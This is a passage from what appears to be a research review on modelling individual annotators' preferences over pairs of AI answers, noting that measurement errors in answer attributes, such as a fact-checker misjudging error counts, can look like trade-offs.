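None of the studies in this section applied these models to comparisons of AI answers, although developers may have done so. Some datasets, such as MultiPref, could supply enough judgements per person. But fitting the models also requires a record of who made each judgement and measurements of every answer's attributes. Mistakes in those measurements can look like trade-offs. If, in 10% of pairs, a fact-checker misidentifies which answer has fewer errors, an annotator who never accepts an extra error will appear to accept one in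 those pairs.
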